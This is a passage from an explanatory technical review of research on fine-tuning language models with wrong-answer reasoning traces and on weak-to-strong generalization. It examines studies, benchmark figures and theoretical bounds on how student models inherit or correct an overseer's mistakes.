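The scores in the table are also the best that each student reached during training. Picking the best of several test scores inflates the result for a student whose accuracy fluctuates, and it can change the ranking. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B reached 23% with wrong-answer traces and 19% with human solutions, but its average scores were 15% and 17%. Gemma-2-2B's average scores were still higher with wrong-answer traces than with human solutions, by 16% to 14% on MATH and 30% to 22% on GSM8K. Chandra and colleagues report that significance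 tests for this student on MATH support their findings, though its lead there is only 10 problems out of 500.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing wrong-answer traces from a mixed set helps. The overseers were smaller than the students but had already been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Each overseer used greedy decoding to write one solution to each MATH training problem. The table gives the students' average scores on four maths tests and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

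| Student | Overseer | No training | Wrong-answer traces | All traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

Wrong-answer traces alone produced between 65% and 83% of the improvement that right-answer traces did. But removing them from the mixed set helped all three students, even though it left fewer demonstrations. (Yuan and colleagues write that the 7B student did better with wrong answers alone than with all traces, but their own figures show the reverse.)

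*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of training on wrong answers. Tian and colleagues collected solutions to maths problems from Qwen3-8B, discarded any longer than 8,192 tokens, and kept about 3,600 with correct answers and about 3,600 with wrong ones. They trained five student models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, for 20 passes through the data. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B. "General reasoning" covers MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two sets of exam questions in many subjects, and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. GLOW is the paper's proposed method for weighting the traces.

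| Training traces | Maths | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right-answer | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong-answer | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Both, with GLOW | 55.2 | 67.3 | 55.9 |

Training on right-answer traces and training on wrong-answer traces gave the same score on maths, but wrong-answer traces gave a score 15 points higher on general reasoning. They led on general reasoning for all five student models, by an average of 12 points. A mixture of both kinds did almost as well as wrong-answer traces alone, so the lower score seems to come from training only on right answers.

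When Tian and colleagues took the training problems from MMLU instead, the advantage of wrong-answer traces mostly disappeared. Their average lead on maths was 2 points, and they had no lead for the 14B and 32B students. On general reasoning, which was now close to the training data, right-answer traces were better by 2 to 5 points for all four Qwen students.

### Were the wrong-answer traces really wrong?

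Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the type of error in every wrong-answer trace. It labelled 2,599 of the 3,660 maths traces (71%) "Evaluation System".

Tian and colleagues took most of their labels from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which lists mistakes in reasoning such as misread problems, false facts and bad arithmetic. They added this category in their instructions to Gemini, with one subtype for incorrect reference answers and another for correct model answers that the grading program misread.

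By the study's own labels, only 1,061 of the 3,660 "wrong" maths traces contain a mistake by the overseer. Tian and colleagues present these labels as evidence that the mistakes are varied, but the labels also suggest that most of this training set was right.

The labels may be unreliable. Gemini had to pick a single category and may have given more weight to a trace's fluency than to the reference answer. When He and colleagues asked models to find the faulty sections of long traces, the best model, GPT-4-turbo, got an F1 score of only 40.8%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the faulty sections and raises few false alarms. Some models, including an earlier Gemini, often accepted faulty traces as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than those models, but someone would have to check the 2,599 traces by hand to find out how many were sound.

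In the MMLU training set, Gemini gave this label to only 2,024 of 8,697 wrong-answer traces (23%), so that set probably contained a larger share of real mistakes. It was also the set where training on wrong answers hurt performance on familiar tasks and helped little elsewhere. This fits the suspicion that the maths traces worked well because most of them were right. But mislabelled right answers should only have matched the right-answer set, not beaten it by 15 points, so the two sets must also have differed in some other way that affected the results.

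Chandra and colleagues' GSM8K result raises a similar question. From 7,473 problems, they obtained 6,913 traces with right answers and 594 with wrong ones. If every problem yielded at least one trace, only 34 yielded both kinds, so nearly all the wrong-answer traces came from problems on which the overseer never matched the reference answer. Some of those problems may have been hard, but these are school maths questions, and when a capable model always disagrees with the answer key, the model may be right.

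### Sound steps

Other wrong-answer traces clearly contain mistakes, but many of their steps are still usable. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four were wrong throughout. Four of the right-answer traces also contained bad reasoning.

One problem asked how many ways there are to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The right-answer trace counted the same three combinations three times and reached the correct total, 9, by luck. A student would probably learn more from the wrong-answer trace, which divided the problem into the proper cases but miscounted two of them and got 15.

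Ten traces are too few for a reliable percentage, but He and colleagues provide a larger sample. Their annotators, who had degrees in the relevant subjects, reviewed 1,236 long traces, most of which automatic checks had flagged as likely to contain errors. On average, they judged 73% of the reasoning useful for reaching the right answer.

Even when an error propagates, most of the reasoning in a trace can still be valid. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the overseer had to find a car's average speed from a graph. It read each grid line as 40 miles when the scale was 20, so it got 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Everything after the misreading follows correctly, including a check that the hourly distances add up to the total. A student could learn from this trace how to compute an average speed and check a sum, though it might also learn to misread graphs.

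Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the student learned the overseer's method without copying its mistake. A counting problem required finding the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The overseer set up this sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, which made its final answer 0 instead of 5. Before training, the student had used the wrong formula. After training on a mix of the overseer's right and wrong traces, it set up the same sum and got the answer right.

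To measure how much the sound steps matter, Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B-IT to write completely flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplied by the square root of 24, divided by the cube root of 4 and got 9.26 instead of 3. They mixed such traces with traces that ended in right answers, varying the proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

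| Training traces for MATH | Loss at the start of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 0.86 | 17% |
| Right-answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Wrong-answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of flawed traces rose. A student trained only on flawed traces did worse than before training, when it solved 12% of the problems without any examples in its prompt. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces worked about as well as training on a mixture that was three-quarters correct. Any gain from the ordinary traces could not have come from the wrong answers themselves, since the completely flawed traces had wrong answers too.

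The drop at 25% is larger than the theory of random mistakes would suggest, because the right step should still have been the most common. But the student had only a few thousand traces, and a model asked to write flawed solutions may keep using the same tricks, which would make some of its errors predictable.

### A familiar style

Chandra and colleagues' other explanation is that model-written traces are easier to learn from because they resemble what the student would write. They measured this resemblance by the student's loss before training, which was 0.86 on human solutions and close to 0.58 on all the model-written sets. The difference may help to explain why human solutions did so badly. But resemblance is not enough, because the completely flawed traces had about the same loss as the right-answer ones and led to 8% accuracy instead of 23%.

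Chandra and colleagues trained three models on their own wrong-answer traces on MATH, and none gained a clear advantage from the familiar style. Gemma-2-2B reached 15% with its own traces and 17% with human solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 20% and 19%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 54% and 56%. Gemma-2-2B did better, at 19%, with wrong-answer traces from the stronger 27B model, which suggests that the content of the steps matters more than their familiarity.

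The researchers also had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% and the larger Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, higher than with either kind of model-written trace. On MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 28% to 46%.

These gains are hard to attribute to familiarity alone. Paraphrasing the MATH solutions lowered their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, only from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases may also have taught the model the answer format, which can raise a score by itself. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, only the paraphrase, not the human solution, ends with the exact "Final Answer" phrase specified in the prompt.

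### Variety and slower learning

Tian and colleagues explain their results differently. They argue that right-answer traces resemble one another, while wrong ones fail in many ways, so a student trained on wrong ones has to learn features of reasoning that hold up across all of them. This argument fits poorly with their own labels, which show that the maths set was less varied than the MMLU set, even though it produced larger gains on unfamiliar tasks. The largest category held 71% of the traces in the maths set and 47% in the MMLU set.

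They also observe that the loss falls more slowly on wrong-answer traces, and take this to mean that the student is less likely to overfit, meaning learn shortcuts that work only on the training problems. If overfitting explained the gap on general reasoning, students trained on right answers should start well and then get worse. Qwen2.5-7B instead improved slightly, scoring 30% on MMLU-Pro after 5 passes through the right-answer maths traces and 33% after 20. With wrong-answer traces, it scored 44% after only 5 passes. The 32B student trained on right answers also kept improving. Any overfitting would have had to happen before the first of these measurements.

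Third, students trained on wrong answers were less certain of the next token while reasoning. Their entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) was about 36% higher. They also used words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often, wrote fewer digits, and were more likely to get at least one answer right when given several attempts at an unfamiliar problem. These results are consistent with the students having a habit of considering alternatives. However, the teacher probably hesitates more on hard problems whether or not it solves them, so the students may have picked up the habit because the problems were hard rather than because the answers were wrong.

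GLOW, short for Gain-based Loss Weighting, builds on the observation about slower learning. It trains on all the traces but gives more weight to those on which the student has stopped improving. If Δ is the amount by which a trace's loss fell since the previous pass, its weight in the next update is

w = α(1 − σ(βΔ))

where α and β are constants and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 1 and β = 12, a trace whose loss hasn't changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. Every trace has a weight of 1 during the first pass. When Tian and colleagues tracked which trace received the most weight at each step, 75% to 80% of these traces had wrong answers early in training, and the share later drifted toward one half.

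Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's average maths score by 2.5 points and its general reasoning score by 1.7 points. Half of the maths gain came from two more correct answers on a 40-question test. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with GLOW scored 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% for the model given ordinary training.

GLOW could be risky with data that contain many real mistakes. Tian and colleagues derive that a trace's loss falls fastest when its gradient agrees with the average gradient of the other traces. Random mistakes have conflicting gradients, so their loss falls slowly and GLOW would give them more weight. Stopping training early to avoid memorising mistakes does roughly the opposite. GLOW may have worked here because so many of the traces with slowly falling loss were right.

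### Harder problems

Sorting traces by whether their answers are right also sorts the problems by difficulty, because a teacher mostly gets easier problems right and harder ones wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, each problem had only one trace, so the right-answer and wrong-answer sets had no problems in common. A student might gain from wrong-answer traces because they show longer and more careful work on harder problems.

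One way to separate these effects is to compare right and wrong traces on the same problems, and Chandra and colleagues' MATH data come close to this. They have 5,809 right-answer and 6,076 wrong-answer traces for 7,500 problems, with at most one of each per problem, so at least 4,385 problems must appear in both sets. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% with the right-answer traces and 19% with the wrong-answer traces. On GSM8K, where the two sets probably shared few problems, the wrong-answer traces did slightly better. This pattern is consistent with problem difficulty accounting for part of the benefit, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

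Large projects that build training data face the same issue. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of checking and filtering answers, and none significantly improved their student models. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that removing programs that failed their tests lowered the student models' accuracy, so they prioritized a wide range of problems over correct solutions. Such a filter removes a problem along with its failed solutions, and it is most likely to remove the hardest ones.

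These findings are a good reason not to filter by default when the overseer is strong, since most of its traces are sound and losing problems hurts the student. They don't show whether to filter a weak overseer's traces. Yuan and colleagues' filter also removed the harder problems, and their students still improved. The student with the weakest overseer, which had 1.5 billion parameters, improved the most, by 5.2 points.

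### Skills that the student already had

Many of the reported gains are too large and too broad for the traces to have taught the underlying skills. After training on Tian and colleagues' wrong-answer maths traces, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MMLU rose from 32% to 64%. MMLU includes subjects such as law, history and medicine, which a few thousand maths solutions could hardly have taught the model. Before this training, the model must already have contained many of the answers but failed to reach them by reasoning or to present them properly.

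Some of the scores before training are lower than guessing would produce. Llama-3.1-8B started at 2.3% on HeadQA, a medical test, and at 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, both of which are multiple-choice. The most likely reason is that the grading program couldn't find an answer in most of its output. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' 7B student scored 14% on GPQA before training, where guessing among four options would give 25%, and 36% after training on wrong answers. That test accounts for a third of the student's average gain from 30.7 to 43.8. Much of the rest seems to reflect better problem-solving, since its score on MATH rose from 60% to 70%.

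Answer format might also explain why students trained on Tian and colleagues' right-answer traces did so badly on general reasoning. Maths answers that pass an automatic check are probably short numbers and formulas, and a student trained only on these could learn to end with a number when a test requires a letter. Training on right-answer traces lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 66% to 42%, which looks more like a problem with giving answers than a loss of knowledge. But the Qwen students showed only small gaps on HeadQA, where the same problem should have appeared. Regrading the outputs by hand would show how much of the 15-point gap comes from format.

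Countdown is a better test of whether wrong-answer traces can teach something new, because the students were much worse at it to begin with. Before training, none of Chandra and colleagues' students solved any puzzles without examples, and Llama-3.1-8B solved 16% with four examples in its prompt. Training on wrong-answer traces raised its score to 21%, while training on right-answer traces raised it to 38%. So Llama could already do most of what it did after training on wrong answers, and right answers taught it considerably more.

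The game itself may be part of the reason. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, one right-answer trace found (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. The matching wrong-answer trace relied on 63 − 6 = 57 without making the 6 from the given numbers, and ended with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. This second trace doesn't show how to find a combination that works, which is the skill the game requires.

### Habits that prepare a student for reinforcement learning

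Wrong solutions can still be useful if a later stage of training supplies the missing feedback. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

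The researchers then briefly fine-tuned Llama on demonstrations before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, which showed four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every demonstration showed these habits but ended in a wrong answer.

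Two controls show that Llama did not simply need practice at writing longer solutions. When the demonstrations contained empty traces, or placeholder tokens matching the length of the real traces, Llama's score stayed at 30% to 35%. Llama therefore benefited from the content of the traces, regardless of whether their conclusions were correct.

This is strong evidence that habits of working can transfer from wrong demonstrations, at least in this game. It is weaker evidence about imitation alone, because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and could correct false steps the student had learned. It also strengthened the useful habits. Llama came to check its work and backtrack more often, and to set subgoals and work backward less often. Without such feedback, a student may check its work often without much benefit. In the long traces that He and colleagues examined, about 68%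 of the passages where a model reconsidered its work did not help it reach the right answer.

### Would the overseer make the same mistake again?

How researchers collect wrong-answer traces affects how random the mistakes are. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem. Because so many MATH problems appear in both of their sets, at least 72% of the wrong-answer traces come from problems that the overseer also answered correctly at least once. Many of its mistakes were therefore ones it didn't always make, like the careless tutor's. They may still not have been random, since a problem counts even if the overseer solved it only once in 64 attempts.

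Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their wrong-answer traces contain the mistakes the overseer makes by default, not random sampling errors. These are closer to systematic mistakes, and adding the traces to right-answer traces lowered the students' scores. But a mistake that recurs on one problem need not follow a rule that applies to others. If the overseer goes wrong differently on each problem, its mistakes can still average out across problems that share steps.

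A harder test would use traces in which every mistake follows the same rule. Misra and colleagues came closest to this by repeating one type of error in each version of their data, and accuracy fell sharply.

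## Students that are more capable than their overseers

People may have to train systems that are better than they are at the task being trained. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable student learns from labels or traces produced by a less capable overseer. The hope is that the student will work out what the task is from the overseer's answers and then use its own knowledge to do it, instead of learning to predict the overseer.

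### How much of the gap a student recovers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by putting a small model in the place of the human overseer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label a new set of problems.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do. Its score is the ceiling.

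The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

In one experiment, the overseer was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which identified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A more capable vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no more accurate than its overseer, and 100% means it is as accurate as it would be after training on correct labels.

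A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. Another vision model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%. PGR also doesn't account for what the student could do before fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, some students beat their much weaker overseers but did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute that spanned seven orders of magnitude.

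| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers | Above 20% even with very weak overseers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest overseers, and up to 40% or more when the overseer was close to the student |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

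Students outperformed their overseers in nearly every combination. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants. None of these students learned from worked solutions, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on weaker models' traces.

Training on flawed labels can still make a model's knowledge easier to extract. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to read the right answer from a large model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on a small model's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. After training on the small model's labels, the large model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the classifier's, so it was answering less well than its internal activity allowed.

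### Equal error rates, different students

An appendix to the same paper tests whether the pattern of mistakes matters when their number stays the same. For each dataset, the researchers made several sets of labels with the same error rate:

- the small model's own labels;
- correct labels with random ones flipped;
- correct labels flipped on the longest questions;
- correct labels flipped on the shortest questions;
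- correct labels flipped where the large model was least sure of its answer, even after training on correct labels;
- correct labels flipped where that same model was right and most confident.

The resulting students varied widely in quality. Accuracy often improved throughout training with random flips, but with the small model's labels it often improved at first and then declined as the student learned the small model's errors. When the flips fell on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster, presumably because length is an easy feature to detect.

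The small model's errors are systematic in the sense that it would give the same wrong answer every time. Yet its students, especially the largest, didn't copy all of them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors when fine-tuning data are limited.

A simpler experiment separates the two kinds of mistake more cleanly. The researchers trained linear classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. The overseer could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the overseer exactly. Trained on the overseer's labels, the student ended up hardly better than the overseer. When the researchers instead randomly flipped correct labels to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

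Another experiment combined random and systematic mistakes by randomly flipping some of the labels from an overseer that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to that of the same overseer without the flips. The student had averaged out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, as the theory predicts.

### Letting the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. Let w be the overseer's probability that the answer is yes, and let ŝ be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The student then trains toward

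target = (1 − α)w + αŝ

The weight α on the student's own answer rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the overseer gives yes a probability of 0.9 and the student leans toward no, which counts as a probability of 0 for yes. With α at 0.75, the target probability for yes is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training favours the student's answer over the overseer's.

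With the weakest overseer and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes. For smaller students, it worked slightly worse than ordinary training. This makes sense because the extra term strengthens the student's existing predictions, and a smaller student's predictions are less likely to be better than the overseer's. The method also sets the cut-off for rounding so that half of the answers in each batch count as yes, which suits balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious equivalent for worked solutions.

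The confidence loss also mostly failed when the small model's answers were very easy to copy. The researchers added a sentence to every question giving the small model's answer as the writer's opinion. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still worked fairly well on a few tasks.

### Why disagreement can measure improvement

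In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its overseer by at least as much as the two disagree. They call this disagreement the misfit.

Suppose a student learns to estimate the monthly rent of flats with one, two and three rooms, whose true rents are 10, 20 and 30 (in hundreds of dollars). The student can represent only straight lines, and it picks the line with the smallest mean squared difference from its overseer's estimates. Overseers A and B are both wrong by 3 on every flat.

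| | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rent | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Overseer A | 13 | 17 | 33 | 9 |
| A's student | 11 | 21 | 31 | 1 |
| Overseer B | 13 | 23 | 33 | 9 |
| B's student | 13 | 23 | 33 | 9 |

No straight line fits A's estimates exactly, so A's student differs from A by 2, 4 and 2. The misfit is the mean of the squares of these differences, which is 8, and the student's error is exactly 8 lower than A's. B's estimates lie on a straight line, so B's student copies them perfectly, with zero misfit and no improvement over B. A student that could also represent curves would copy A perfectly too and lose the advantage.

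The theorem says that

student's error ≤ overseer's error − misfit

It makes four assumptions:

- Errors and misfit are mean squared differences.
- The student can represent the true function.
- The functions the student can represent form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the overseer's answers.

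The proof is geometric. Treat every function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their mean squared difference. Call the overseer w, the truth t and the student s. Since s and t both belong to a convex set, so does the whole line between them. If the angle at s between the directions to w and t were less than 90 degrees, a small step from s toward t would bring the student closer to w. But s is already the closest point in the set, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to such angles, then gives

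|w − t|² ≥ |w − s|² + |s − t|²

which is the same inequality rearranged.

Disagreement isn't useful in itself, since a student that has learned nothing also disagrees with its overseer. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the better one labelled data for the worse one, the misfit between them measured how much worse the student was than its overseer. That student could not represent the true function.

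*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy, but requires an unusual training loss. Ordinary training minimises Σ w log(w/s), where w and s are the probabilities that the overseer and student give each answer. This penalises the student most for giving a low probability to an answer the overseer considers likely. The extended theorem instead requires minimising Σ s log(s/w), which penalises the student most for favouring an answer the overseer considers unlikely.

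### Where the theorem fails for language models

Convexity is the least realistic assumption. It holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer and the outputs are plain numbers, as in the rent example. It fails when that layer's output passes through a sigmoid to become a probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by averaging k classifiers on top of a fixed model, which leaves an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, and the functions it can reach need not form a convex set.

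Real students may also be unable to represent the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the overseer for three larger models from the same family, with 100 classifiers on top of each. On four language datasets, larger students disagreed more with the overseer and had a lower loss, as the theory suggests. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the guarantee failed. The students had a substantial loss even with correct labels. When the researchers measured errors against the best possible student instead of the truth, the misfit and the gain matched much more closely.

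Charikar and colleagues saw a similar discrepancy when they predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They trained eight students, each on labels from a different small model, and estimated each student's error by subtracting the misfit from the overseer's error. The result was too low for all eight students. The lowest was 0.90, for a student whose true error was 1.07. That student was still the best of the eight, so the calculation may be useful as a rule of thumb. It requires an estimate of the overseer's error, and therefore some correct labels.

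The theorem also concerns loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A more basic difficulty for language models is that a large model can probably represent most of what a small one does. With unlimited data and complete training, it would be in the same position as B's student. Any improvement then has to come from the limits of its training or from what it learned before.

### Mistakes with correct neighbours

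A student may also resist copying a mistake because it treats similar problems alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule would wrongly label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive, but would label "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. A student that recognises the two as near paraphrases will tend to give them the same label, so it can't easily copy both of the rule's labels.

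The argument works only if the wrongly labelled texts have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call this condition expansion, and it requires any sufficiently large share p of the wrongly labelled texts to have neighbours that make up more than c × p of the correctly labelled texts. Suppose c is one half and 20% of labels are wrong. A student that copies the mistake on 40% of the wrongly labelled texts agrees with the overseer on an extra 8% of all texts. But the neighbours of those texts make up more than 20% of the correctly labelled texts, which is more than 16% of all texts. A student that always treats neighbours alike gets these wrong too, so copying the mistakes raises its training error.

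Real students don't always treat neighbours alike, so the bounds of Lang and colleagues require consistency only on average. The bounds also assume that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. Lang and colleagues also explain what they call coverage expansion, in which a student does well on texts that the overseer didn't label. The student's answers on these texts carry over from labelled neighbours.

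Whether two problems are neighbours depends on how the student represents them. A student that represents each review only by how often each word appears can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule exactly. Neighbours also don't protect the no-carry tutor's student if it groups problems by whether they need the carry.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that this account explains correction only by the student's failure to fit wrong labels. They show that a student can fit all the wrong labels in its training data and still avoid the same errors on new problems, if those errors don't match the main patterns in its internal representations. The student falls short of its ceiling because of the part of the task that it can represent and the overseer can't. In experiments with 150 small models and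 52 language models, their measure of this part correlated strongly with how well students did, and it can be calculated without correct labels.

### When longer training brings the errors back

If limited training keeps a student from copying its overseer, more training should make the student worse. Burns and colleagues found that it often did, especially when the student was much more capable than the overseer. To estimate how much performance was lost, they picked the best point to stop training using correct labels, which a developer would not have. On the language datasets, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the overseer's labels to decide when to stop. On the preference task, it added about 5 points.

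Accuracy sometimes began to fall before the student had finished its first pass through the data. Memorising individual labels can't explain that, because it had not yet seen any example twice. The student must have been learning patterns in the overseer's mistakes that carried over to new problems.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a bound that works in both directions:

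|student's error − overseer's error| ≤ C√(disagreement)

where C is a constant. If the disagreement is zero, the two errors are equal. A student can be much better than its overseer only if the disagreement stays large, yet training works to reduce it. The bound doesn't rule out a student that is worse than its overseer.

Yao and colleagues tested this on a task of choosing the less harmful of two responses. They trained larger GPT-2 models on 4,000 labels from the smallest GPT-2 model, which was right 90.95% of the time. With more passes through the data, the larger models disagreed with their overseer less and became less accurate. The largest, GPT-2-XL, ended up below 90.95%. Perfect imitation would have given it the same accuracy as its overseer, so it probably also memorised some of the 4,000 labels in ways that didn't generalise.

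Limited data can restrain a student in a similar way to early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a linear student trained to convergence on m labels. The student can move in only m directions, so when m is small it can't reproduce the overseer exactly. This limit can help even when the student has no more capacity than the overseer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves for its own setting that early stopping can improve the student when data are plentiful, but isn't necessary when they are limited.

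*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a theoretical model where both the overseer and the student's starting knowledge are biased, training on the overseer's labels doesn't converge to the right function as the amount of data grows.

Pretraining may still protect the student if the bias is small enough. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student that starts fairly close to the right solution. Near that solution, the correct part of the training signal pulls the student inward and the overseer's systematic bias pulls it elsewhere. One condition for the student to surpass its overseer is

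φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2)

where φ is a limit on the strength of the bias, μ measures how steeply the true loss curves around the solution, and τ describes the geometry of the surrounding region. If τ is 0.5, for example, the bias can be at most half of μ. This gives a mathematical form to the hope that an honest student can tolerate a small number of mistakes, though nobody can simply read these constants off a language model.

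### Choosing an overseer by what the student inherits

A more accurate overseer can produce a less accurate student. Suppose overseer C sets every rent 2 too high. C's mean squared error is 4, compared with 9 for A. But C's estimates lie on a straight line, so its student learns the whole error and also ends with 4, while A's student ends with 1. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this observation into a general theory of how to choose and combine overseers.

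They divide an overseer's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For a student that finds the closest function it can represent, as in the example,

student's error = floor + the part it can represent

improvement over the overseer = the part it can't represent − floor

The floor is the error the student would have with correct labels. It is zero for the rents, because the true rents lie on a straight line. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the overseers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The two cases differ only in the direction of the overseers' largest error.

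An overseer's accuracy is a somewhat useful guide to its value to the student. In a simulated group of overseers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when the overseers' errors spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

Comparing overseers with one another doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two possible truths under which the overseers give the same answers and the resulting students are the same. Under one truth, training on the first overseer's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. Under the other, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. Even with unlimited unlabelled problems, nobody can tell which truth holds, or therefore whether the training helped. Agreement among overseers also can't reveal a mistake they all share.

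Choosing good weights for m overseers means estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is, so a few correct labels can be enough. With n correct labels, the expected error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most v(m − 1)/n, where v is a bound on the labels' mean square. For five overseers, 100 correct labels and v = 1, this bound is 0.04. Choosing weights takes far fewer labels than training the student from scratch, but even 100 reliable labels may be hard to get when people can't judge the task. The theory covers only squared error and linear students, and all of the paper's experiments are synthetic.

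### Small models as stand-ins for people

A student has probably learned about common human misconceptions in pretraining, but it has had much less reason to learn what mistakes a particular small model makes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that human errors may therefore be easier for a capable student to imitate, which would make their results too optimistic.

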